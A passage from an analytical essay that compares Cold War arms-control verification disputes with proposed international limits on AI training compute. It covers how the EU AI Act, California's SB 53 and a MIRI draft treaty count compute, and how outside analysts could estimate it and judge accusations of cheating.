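Vagueness does the most harm later, when the two sides have to apply the term to a real weapon and may trust each other less than when they signed. The harm is greater if one government has told its legislature that the term is clear, as Kissinger did in 1972. The Krasnoyarsk case also suggests that precise language is useful even when it fails to prevent a breach. Moscow could not defend a warning radar in the middle of Siberia by offering another reading of the treaty, so it had to lie about the radar's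 purpose, and eventually the radar was no longer worth the effort of maintaining the lie.

Negotiators can reduce the harm from an open question by agreeing on a rule that applies until they settle it. Under SALT II, the two sides would decide in the SCC which future aircraft counted as heavy bombers, but the treaty gave no specific criteria to use in the meantime. START's drafters could not tell whether the 40% rule would suit a missile with a fundamentally new front section, and they left that to the commission too. But until it agreed, such a missile would count as carrying the largest number of warheads it had flown with, and each country could have no more than two such types, so neither side could gain much by dragging out the talks. In the quarrel over the American tubes and bombers, the two governments had no agreed interim figure, and for eight years Washington's count started from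 800 and Moscow's from 901.

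## What counts as AI training compute

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The United States and China have only made promises about safety. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a mechanism for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents was not yet operating. Later in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

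Those promises already raise questions of wording. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", while China's news agency wrote of keeping AI "under human control". A rule about "major" actions would need to define "major", as the 1972 agreement needed to define "heavy".

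If governments agree on a limit, it may well be on training compute, because two laws and several draft treaties already use it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A developer first pre-trains the model on a vast amount of data. It then improves the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. The developer may also use AI models to write some of the training material (synthetic data) or train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). The laws and drafts differ on which of these steps count.

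### Laws and drafts that set a number

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that, as a general rule, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

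The California law SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Developers above the threshold with revenues over $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

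Neither law bans large training runs, but some draft treaties would. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

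Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Negotiators would see this policy disagreement and have to settle it. They could more easily miss a disagreement about how to count compute, because two governments can sign a treaty with the same threshold while meaning different quantities.

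### Where the definitions part

| Item | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts as a training run |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless publicly accessible | Not named | Not named |
| Failed runs | Excluded if only people learned from them | Not named | Each is a training run |
| Fine-tuning | Added to the model's total | Added to the model's total | Has its own limit of 10^23 |
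| Training of the larger model used in distillation | Excluded | Not named | Not named |
| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count | The higher of the actual count and a 16-bit equivalent |
| Chips at several sites | No separate rule, since the total belongs to the model | No separate rule, since the total belongs to the model | One cluster if fast links join them or they work together |

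The Commission's rule on synthetic data is the most precise of the three. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count, because nobody may be able to tell that data from other material on the internet. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. Publishing the data would help its competitors, so few developers may want to do it, but a developer just above a limit might.

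For reinforcement learning, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts, but do not mention the compute used to run it. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own language models, follows the Commission's method and counts 32 extra chips used only to score answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. That fits the general rule, since the scores shaped the model. Another developer might treat scoring as part of the excluded compute and report a lower figure for identical work.

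The Commission also gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The provider must use the wider cumulative total to determine whether a model has crossed 10^25. One model could therefore have two correct totals. In the July 2025 text, a cross-reference for the term's meaning also points to the wrong paragraph, which is about enforcement and comes three paragraphs before the definition.

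Distillation produces the largest gaps. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10^26 on a smaller one that learns from it. Under the Commission's rule, the smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one but includes the compute used to generate any private data. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would add the two, giving 1.1 × 10^27, which is above his limit of 10^27.

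Even the EU rule has confused people. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge said in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a distilled model takes the original model's compute into account, but the annex excludes the original model's training. The blog's reading still has some basis in the text, because the guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's life. The original's legal duties might therefore carry over even if its compute does not.

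Numerical precision matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often perform twice as many on 8-bit ones. The MIRI draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one operation, as it does in the EU, while a 32-bit operation counts as more than one.

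The MIRI definition gives no rate for converting operations between precisions. Measured by bit length, a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones. Measured by speed on an Nvidia H100, it equals about 15, because the chip performs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. A run of 10^23 32-bit operations would therefore count as 2 × 10^23 by length, but as 1.5 × 10^24 by speed, which is above the ban threshold. This would rarely matter because developers now do most of their training at lower precision, but a treaty could specify the rate in one sentence.

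### Runs, models and sites

The MIRI draft limits each training run, while the two laws add up the compute used to train a model. If a developer fine-tunes an old model with 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP and later does so again, each run is below the draft's limit of 10^23, but together they are 80% above it. SALT II prevented a similar problem with missile silos by fixing the original size as the baseline for any enlargement. Scher and colleagues wanted to prevent "large modifications" to old models, which suggests that the two runs should count together, but their definitions do not require this.

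The draft and its commentary also conflict on new models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The draft defines post-training as any training run after pre-training and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning would be illegal. But according to the commentary, this limit is "meant to apply" to models that already existed when the agreement took effect. One government could rely on the article and another on the commentary.

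Approval in advance would catch most of these cases. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 in writing before it began, so they would argue about a permit rather than a suspected breach. The gap would remain for smaller runs, since a developer could in principle train the same model in ten steps of 9 × 10^21 each, for a total of 9 × 10^22, without approval.

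Some rules apply to groups of chips, so they depend on whether chips in separate buildings count as one group. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or networked to work together. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the link speed threshold at 100 gigabits a second, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Two data centres joined at 50 gigabits a second would be one cluster under the MIRI draft and two under the Californian bill.

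Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be too slow to be worth trying. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a developer secretly linked ten such groups, the time would fall to about 73 days. The draft forbids this because the chips would be working together, but each group would still look legal from outside.

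### One developer, several totals

Suppose that a treaty limits training compute to 10^26 FLOP without saying what counts. A developer spends 0.8 × 10^26 on pre-training, 0.3 on reinforcement learning, 0.2 on synthetic data and 0.1 on failed runs. Whether it has broken the limit depends on the rule:

| What counts | Total (× 10^26 FLOP) | Above the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training only | 0.8 | No |
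| The largest single run | 0.8 | No |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 1.0 | No, exactly at it |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, the items California's law names | 1.1 | Yes |
| EU method, if the synthetic data is public | 1.1 | Yes |
| EU method, if the synthetic data is private | 1.3 | Yes |
| Everything | 1.4 | Yes |

The developer could honestly report 0.8 while a foreign government honestly calculated 1.4, which is 75% higher. Some people hold the position in the first row. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training or also post-training and running the finished model.

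The two EU rows assume that people learned from the failed runs but that none of the compute in those runs contributed to the final model. If a developer restarted a crashed run from a saved copy, the compute used before that copy was saved did contribute to the final model and should count. The total would therefore depend on records of the crash, which no foreign observer would have.

The EU rules also require a provider's estimate to be accurate, in its best judgement, only to within 30% of the figure it reports. If this developer reported 1.3 × 10^26, the true total could be anywhere from 0.91 × 10^26 to 1.69 × 10^26. Even a report of 1.4 × 10^26 would allow a true total of 0.98 × 10^26, which is below the limit. The margin is sensible for a company estimating its compute before training starts. A treaty with the same margin would also need a rule like the one that excused slight breaches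 of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and negotiators would have to define how large a slight breach could be.

If the rule is cumulative, a company that fine-tunes another company's model must add its own compute to the amount used to train the original, which the original developer may keep secret. An error in that baseline would distort the total, just as errors about the SS-13 could distort American conclusions about the SS-25.

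### Twenty thousand chips for ninety days

An outside analyst has to work from hardware. The Commission's formula for estimating compute from chips is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose that the analyst sees 20,000 chips running for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that:

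20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

This is well below the limit of 10^26. But if the developer used lower-precision numbers and the chips ran twice as fast, the total would be 1.24 × 10^26, which is above the limit. The analyst sees the same building and chips in both cases.

Utilisation adds to the problem, because chips often achieve a smaller share of their peak at the faster setting:

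| Peak speed assumed | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 operations a second | 4.7 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^15 operations a second | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.24 × 10^26 | 1.56 × 10^26 |

The Commission assumed 50% in its examples where it had no measured figure. Using 30% instead would lower the result by 40%, which is more than the margin of error the Commission permits.

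DeepSeek-V3 is a real test of the method. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit. An analyst who took the chip's 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed 40% utilisation would calculate 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 3 × 10^24, which implies a utilisation of only about 15%. Using the 16-bit peak would have produced a much closer estimate, 4 × 10^24, even though it assumes the wrong precision.

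A wrong assumption about precision would also push every estimate for a country's data centres in the same direction, as the wrong seismic correction did for Soviet nuclear tests.

The analyst also has to know what the chips were used for. If they were used to answer customers' questions for a third of the 90 days, the higher estimate falls from 1.24 × 10^26 to 0.83 × 10^26. If the 20,000 chips were split between two sites, an analyst who treated the sites as separate projects would count two runs of 6.2 × 10^25 instead of one of 1.24 × 10^26.

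A treaty could avoid some of this by counting what observers can see, as SALT II did with missiles. It could assume that every chip is training at full speed in its fastest number format whenever it is switched on. The 20,000 chips would then count as 3.1 × 10^26 operations, five times the first estimate. Observers could easily apply this rule, but it would count chips as training even when they were only serving customers, so developers would resist it unless the limit was much higher.

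### The A800 and the H800

American export controls show how companies respond to an exact limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of about 4,990 (312 × 16) and a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

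Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 at AI arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it offered them the H800, a version of the H100 with the data rate cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both chips were legal because the restriction applied only to chips that met both the speed and data-rate conditions. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can reduce the traffic between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

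In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on data rates. It kept the score, now called Total Processing Performance, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area. The A800 scored about 4,990 and the H800 about 15,800, so both now needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to let sales resume that summer.

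By November 2026 the argument had moved to who could use chips outside China. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country. According to a news report reproduced in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The exemption may leave another gap in the controls if Chinese customers can still rent chips from American companies in those countries.

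Trump suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Designers would find it harder to stay just under a standard like "most advanced" than just under a score of 4,800, but the two governments could argue about what "most advanced" meant.

Nvidia wasn't cheating when it designed chips to comply with the Commerce Department's rule. The department could change the rule on its own because it had written it alone, whereas two governments with a treaty would both have to agree to a change. Until they did, developers would probably train right up to the limit, which would make legal runs look suspicious. If every developer aimed for 95% of the limit and outsiders' estimates had a standard error of 30%, about 43% of legal runs would appear to exceed it.

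### A filter or a ground for accusation

Supporters of compute thresholds have a good practical argument. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, but developers know roughly how much compute they will use because they have to reserve thousands of chips in advance. Large runs are also expensive, so the rule doesn't affect most companies and researchers. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls thresholds a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable.

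But *Beyond Training* also points out that the existing thresholds ignore inference, the computing a finished model does when people use it. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem, without any more training. Training methods are also improving, so 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model in a few years than it does now. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

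Outsiders also disagree about which models exceed a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets California's threshold of 10^26, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, has estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceeded that threshold. Scher and colleagues put even DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24, only 25 times below it.

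In the EU, a mistake of this kind does limited harm. A company whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but crossing it is not an offence, and the company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough. If the company and the Commission disagree about the count, officials can ask for the company's records and a court can decide. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has also gained powers to compel information and carry out inspections.

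In a treaty that banned runs above a limit, the same mistake could lead one state to accuse another of cheating. Scher and colleagues think numerical caps prevent disputes over vague language, and cite the 150-kiloton test limit of 1974 as a precedent. They are right that nobody argued about what 150 kilotons meant, but the American and Soviet governments still argued for years about how large the Soviet tests were. A limit in FLOP would be worse, because governments could argue about both what counts as a FLOP and how many a run used.

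The MIRI draft would also make the consequences of a counting error more serious. It provides that a project that lacks authorisation and breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser would not have to prove intent, which is often impossible to do. A developer could therefore face the most serious charge in the agreement because it left synthetic data out of its total.

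For these reasons, compute works better as a filter than as the sole basis for an accusation. In the first example, the widest count was 1.75 times the narrowest, and in the second, the assumption about precision doubled the estimate. Combined, these differences could lead two people estimating honestly to figures about 3.5 times apart, even if they made no error in the number of chips or the time. An outside estimate of twice the limit would therefore prove little, but an estimate of 20 times the limit would be strong evidence unless the dispute was about distillation.

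### Proposals to declare and check compute

The simplest proposal is to make developers declare their training compute and show how they calculated it. The EU already requires a company that will pass 10^25 floating-point operations to report its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. *Thomson* shows that a developer can publish such a calculation stage by stage, with its scoring chips listed separately. A treaty could require the same breakdown so that readers can see what the company counted. A foreign government would still have to trust the entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical means of checking that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

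According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments to the bill removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The MIRI draft would require much more. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities and register the location, type and quantity of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the country would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors would be on site.

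This would settle several of the analyst's questions, because the register gives the number and type of chips, and the code shows the precision and purpose of the run. Exact measurement would also matter less. The duty to declare starts at 10^22, a hundredth of the banned level, so a secret run that outsiders estimated at 10^24 would almost certainly be a breach even if their estimate was several times too high. The accuser would only have to show that the run existed and that nobody had declared it.

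That is the draft's best answer to ambiguity, but it asks for more openness than rival governments have usually accepted. The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors read its companies' training code. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to send all their missile-test signals unencrypted until 1991. The draft also leaves some definitions for later, including a precise definition of an AI chip, and allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Governments could disagree about which rule covers a large model that reads medical records.

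The parties would also have to revise the thresholds. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes another draft, by Miotti and Wasil, under which the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Regular reviews would help keep the threshold up to date, but a training run lasting several months could start under one threshold and finish under another, so the treaty would have to specify which applied.

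Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which could eventually replace some inspections. A chip that counted its own operations would give a figure that did not depend on the developer's honesty. But the count would need interpreting, because chips often repeat part of a calculation to save memory. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (roughly, a piece of a word) of training data. Repeating the first stage of the calculation in full raises that to eight. The Commission excludes the repeated work but a simple counter would include it, so the developer in the first example could declare 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training while its chips recorded 1.07 × 10^26.

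## Telling a breach from a loophole, a dispute or a false alarm

Even a chip that counted its own operations would leave two governments to argue about which operations the treaty covered. Earlier arms treaties produced many arguments of this kind, and some of them now have an answer. The table gives the most likely answers on the public evidence:

| Case | Was the alleged fact right? | Was the text clear? | Was there a breach? | Was the suspected motive borne out? |
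| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra Soviet silos, 1973 | Silos yes, missile launchers no | Yes | No | No |
| SS-19 missile | Yes | No, "heavy" had no definition | No | Partly: Moscow knew what Washington wanted |
| Coded telemetry | Yes | No, it turned on what "impedes" verification | Probably | Unproven |
| SS-25 missile | Probably | Mostly | Likely | Probably, unless Moscow had its own way of counting throw-weight |
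| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it was for early warning, not missile defence |
| Thule and Fylingdales radars | Yes | Mostly, but silent on modernising | Arguably | No |
| Soviet test yields | No, not far above 150 kilotons | Yes, except for "slight" breaches | No large one | No |
| Vela flash, 1979 | Probably | Yes | Yes, if a member state did it | Unknown |
| Kara Sea tremor, 1997 | No | Yes | No | No |
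| Lop Nur, 2020 | Unknown | Not for very small tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9M729 missile | Very probably | Mostly | Almost certainly | Partly: the cover-up yes, the original purpose is uncertain |
| Aegis Ashore launchers | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Converted American tubes and bombers | Yes | No, on how permanent the work had to be | Not shown | No |

These cases are famous because governments quarrelled over them, so we can't use them to estimate how often accusations are right in general. In these cases, accusers were least accurate about motive, as at Krasnoyarsk, where the Americans were wrong only about the radar's purpose.

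### What the law adds

The usual rules for reading a treaty come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention took effect in January 1980 and covers only later treaties between its members, so it never formally governed the SALT agreements. The United States has not ratified it. Lawyers still apply most of its rules because they regard them as customary law that binds every state.

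Article 31 requires a good-faith reading that gives words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes side agreements among all the parties, and a document from one party if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. The common understanding on silo dimensions therefore counts as context, but the American statement on heavy missiles doesn't, because Moscow never accepted it. A treaty's purpose can help in choosing between two meanings that the words allow, but it is a poor basis for adding a limit that the other side refused to sign.

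Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratification, which is a narrower duty than obeying every clause. The White House's 1984 summary, reprinted in Senator McClure's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984), called Soviet encryption before 1981 the violation of a legal obligation. To support this, the White House had to show that the encryption defeated SALT II's purpose, but its public summary didn't include that argument. It could have made a decent one, since neither side would have signed limits that it couldn't check.

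The date when the duty ended is also less clear than the official account suggests. Humphrey claimed in 1980 that Moscow had twice publicly denied having any such duty under SALT II. If so, that was a bad sign, but denying the duty does not end it. Under Article 18, a state ends the duty only by announcing that it will not join the treaty.

Under Article 60, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A treaty with many members is harder to end this way because the other members must agree unanimously, but a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

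Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an injured state to notify the other parties before it withdraws and, except in special urgency, to wait at least three months for objections. In 2018 Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days over the 9M729 missile. The shorter deadline mattered little in practice, because the INF Treaty, like SALT II, had a clause that let a party withdraw on six months' notice by citing its "supreme interests". A government that uses such a clause doesn't have to prove a breach.

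### Why circumvention is hard to prove

SALT II was meant to ban evasion as well as breach. In Article XII, each side agreed not to circumvent the treaty's provisions "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (text published by the American Presidency Project), but the treaty did not define "circumvent".

The word "circumvent" in Article XII of SALT II is hard to define sensibly. If it covered everything that worked against the treaty's purpose, the exact limits would be pointless. A missile 4.9% longer than its predecessor would then be legal under the rule on new types but illegal under Article XII. If the word covered only what other articles already banned, Article XII would add nothing. The clause makes most sense as a ban on getting a prohibited result by a route the other articles don't mention, such as having an ally build the extra missiles.

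An accuser would have to identify the provision, show that the conduct produced the result the provision was meant to prevent, and show that no other provision allowed the conduct. The last step is usually the hardest. Under SALT II, the accused could nearly always cite Article X, which expressly permitted modernisation and replacement, subject to the rest of the treaty.

Alleging circumvention is much easier. A critic needs only to dislike a weapon and have a view of the treaty's purpose, on which the two sides seldom agree. Humphrey called the SS-19 an obvious circumvention because he thought Article II of the Interim Agreement was meant to stop Soviet missiles from getting larger. That was the American aim, but the Soviets evidently also aimed to keep the SS-19, and the text was a compromise between these aims.

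### A procedure for an analyst

The cases suggest an order of work for anyone who has to judge an accusation:

1. Establish the facts, with error bars. Random scatter and a shared error need separate estimates. McClure told the Senate that some Soviet tests had exceeded 300 kilotons and claimed 95% confidence that they were violations. Sykes later put the largest test of the period at about 170. If the figure of 95% allowed only for scatter, it said nothing about a wrong correction for the rock.
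2. List every reading that the text can reasonably bear, before checking which of them the facts would break.
3. Consult the negotiating record. Under Article 32 of the United Nations convention, the record can confirm a meaning, or settle one that is ambiguous, obscure or absurd. It can't replace clear words. The analyst should look for what the other side accepted, since his own delegation's hopes prove little.
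4. Write down what each explanation predicts, including the dull ones.
5. Look for the evidence on which the predictions differ most.

The first two steps sort most cases. If the facts are solid and the conduct breaks the rule on every reasonable reading, it is a violation. If it breaks the rule on only some reasonable readings, the two sides have an interpretive dispute. If it breaks the rule on none, it is lawful, though it may exploit a loophole. If the error bars are too wide to tell, the analyst should call the finding an anomaly.

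A 1975 episode shows why the last two steps matter. American infrared satellites picked up intense radiation from the western Soviet Union, and some analysts suspected that the Soviets were using lasers to blind them, which would have broken the ban on interference. The State Department concluded that the source was several large fires on broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation doubted this, citing reports that weather satellites had found no natural source strong enough and that the energy was 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a natural fire.

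A map of the pipelines and a spectrum of the radiation would probably have shown whether the source was a laser or a gas fire. A laser emits a narrow band of wavelengths in a narrow beam, and we would expect an experimental one to be at a weapons test site, whereas a gas fire on a pipeline radiates over a broad band in all directions. Heritage reported that the locations matched no known Soviet test facility and seemed to find this suspicious, but it is evidence for fires. The brightness was a fair objection to that explanation, though it was a better reason to check the measurement than to assume a laser.

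The accused state's reply is evidence too. Milburn and Watman, in their Mershon Center paper, treated Soviet answers to American queries as part of verification, since a forthcoming answer should increase confidence. But a reply is useful evidence only if honest and cheating governments tend to respond differently. Suppose a cheating government would refuse to answer 90% of the time and an honest but secretive one 80% of the time. A refusal would then raise the estimated probability of cheating from 5% to only 5.6%.

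### How much a suspicious sign proves

Suppose 50 of 1,000 activities (5%) involve cheating. A certain sign appears in 40% of the cheating cases and 10% of the innocent ones, so it is four times as likely under cheating. It will appear in 20 cheating cases and 95 innocent ones, so about 17% of the activities that show the sign (20 of 115) involve cheating.

The same calculation is easier in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. One such sign multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 19, or 17%. Three such signs, if independent, multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 19, or 77%.

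This result depends heavily on the signs being independent. Suppose the three signs are three Soviet tests that each seem too large under the same correction for the rock. In the extreme case, where the first sign guarantees the other two whether or not anyone is cheating, the second and third add no evidence and the chance stays at 17%. Real cases often fall between this and full independence. If the second and third signs were each only twice as likely with cheating as without it, given the signs before them, the odds would be 16 to 19, or 46%.

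The starting figure matters as well:

| Chance of cheating before any sign | After one sign, or three that share one assumption | After three independent signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 39% |
| 5% | 17% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

Nobody can look up the right starting figure. Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that the general level of compliance with treaties can't be measured. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. An analyst therefore has to choose a starting figure and state it. Two people who agree about every piece of evidence can still reach 17% and 50% because one of them trusted Moscow less to begin with.

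Checking an assumption that the signs share can therefore be more useful than collecting a fourth sign. To raise the probability of cheating from 5% to 90%, an analyst needs evidence 171 times as likely under cheating as under innocence. Four independent signs of the kind above would be enough (4⁴ = 256), and one internal document like Katayev's note on Krasnoyarsk might be too. Ten more seismograms with the same correction would not be enough, because an error in the correction would affect them all.

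### Testing the "pattern of violations"

The Reagan administration argued that Soviet violations formed a pattern, and that officials should therefore judge each doubtful case in light of the others. This argument is defensible, though arms control supporters often dismissed it as propaganda.

A government that has broken one treaty and lied about it is more likely to have broken another. If Krasnoyarsk raised the initial estimate of the chance of cheating elsewhere from 5% to 20%, the same weak sign would then imply a 50% chance instead of 17%. Several weak cases can also make it likely that at least one is right. With five unrelated suspicions, each with a 17% chance of being right, that likelihood is about 62%. The White House's 1984 summary said that known violations raise suspicions of undetected ones, which is reasonable when detection is imperfect. Heritage had argued in 1978 that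 the range of alleged infractions mattered most for what it revealed about Soviet attitudes.

Later evidence supported parts of this argument, and anyone who concluded in 1985 that Soviet leaders were willing to break treaties knowingly was right. Moscow admitted that Krasnoyarsk was a violation, and the SS-25 probably broke the limit on new types. In 1992 Russia also acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, as the Reagan reports had alleged.

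Problems arose when officials used the pattern to support particular charges. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the 1987 directive on Soviet noncompliance, repeated the February 1985 argument that the radar and four weaker findings together pointed to a defence of all Soviet territory.

Someone who treated the five activities as independent signs, each four times as likely under a plan for a national defence, would raise the probability of such a plan from 5% to 98% (multiplying odds of 1:19 by 4⁵, or 1,024). But the signs weren't independent, because each activity was suspicious largely because it could contribute to a national defence if the others did too. The radar turned out to have a different purpose. The analysts also didn't have the explanation found in Katayev's papers, a missile-defence research programme. That programme would also have produced new components and odd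 tests, so those signs did little to distinguish it from preparations for a real defence.

McClure's list for the Senate has the same fault more plainly. It contains 12 alleged violations of SALT II, nine of the ABM Treaty and ten violations or circumventions of the Interim Agreement. One of the nine ABM Treaty entries is a nationwide missile defence made up of radars, air-defence missiles and a mobile system that already have their own entries. The list also includes the SS-19, although even Heritage thought it went against only the American idea of the Interim Agreement's spirit.

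A long list of suspicious activities is also weak evidence of cheating unless the reader knows how many activities the compiler examined. In the example of 1,000 activities, a critic who published every suspicious one would list 115, of which 95 would be innocent.

The 1987 directive also shows how a pattern can survive contrary evidence. In 1986, investigators looked into continuing reports of toxin attacks in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan and confirmed none. The directive held that there was therefore "no basis for amending" the earlier finding that the Soviet Union had been involved in such attacks. The attacks could have stopped, but the failure to confirm any of the new reports was a reason to trust the similar older ones somewhat less.

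A record of cheating is a good reason to raise the initial estimate that a country is cheating again, but only once, and to raise it most where the temptation is similar. The Soviets built the radar at Krasnoyarsk because a legal site would have cost more. That is some evidence that they broke other rules that were expensive to follow, but weak evidence that they tested at 175 kilotons instead of 150, which would have gained them almost nothing.

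### Ambiguity or shallow treaties?

The choice of starting figure also depends on why states break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought deliberate cheating was the less common reason. They traced many problems to ambiguous texts, governments that lacked the capacity to keep their promises, and social or economic changes that nobody controlled. They also gave reasons to expect compliance. Governments sign treaties that suit their interests, they can't reconsider every commitment each week, and their officials follow rules by habit. Officials who oppose a treaty usually argue over its interpretation, because they would have a hard time persuading colleagues to violate it outright.

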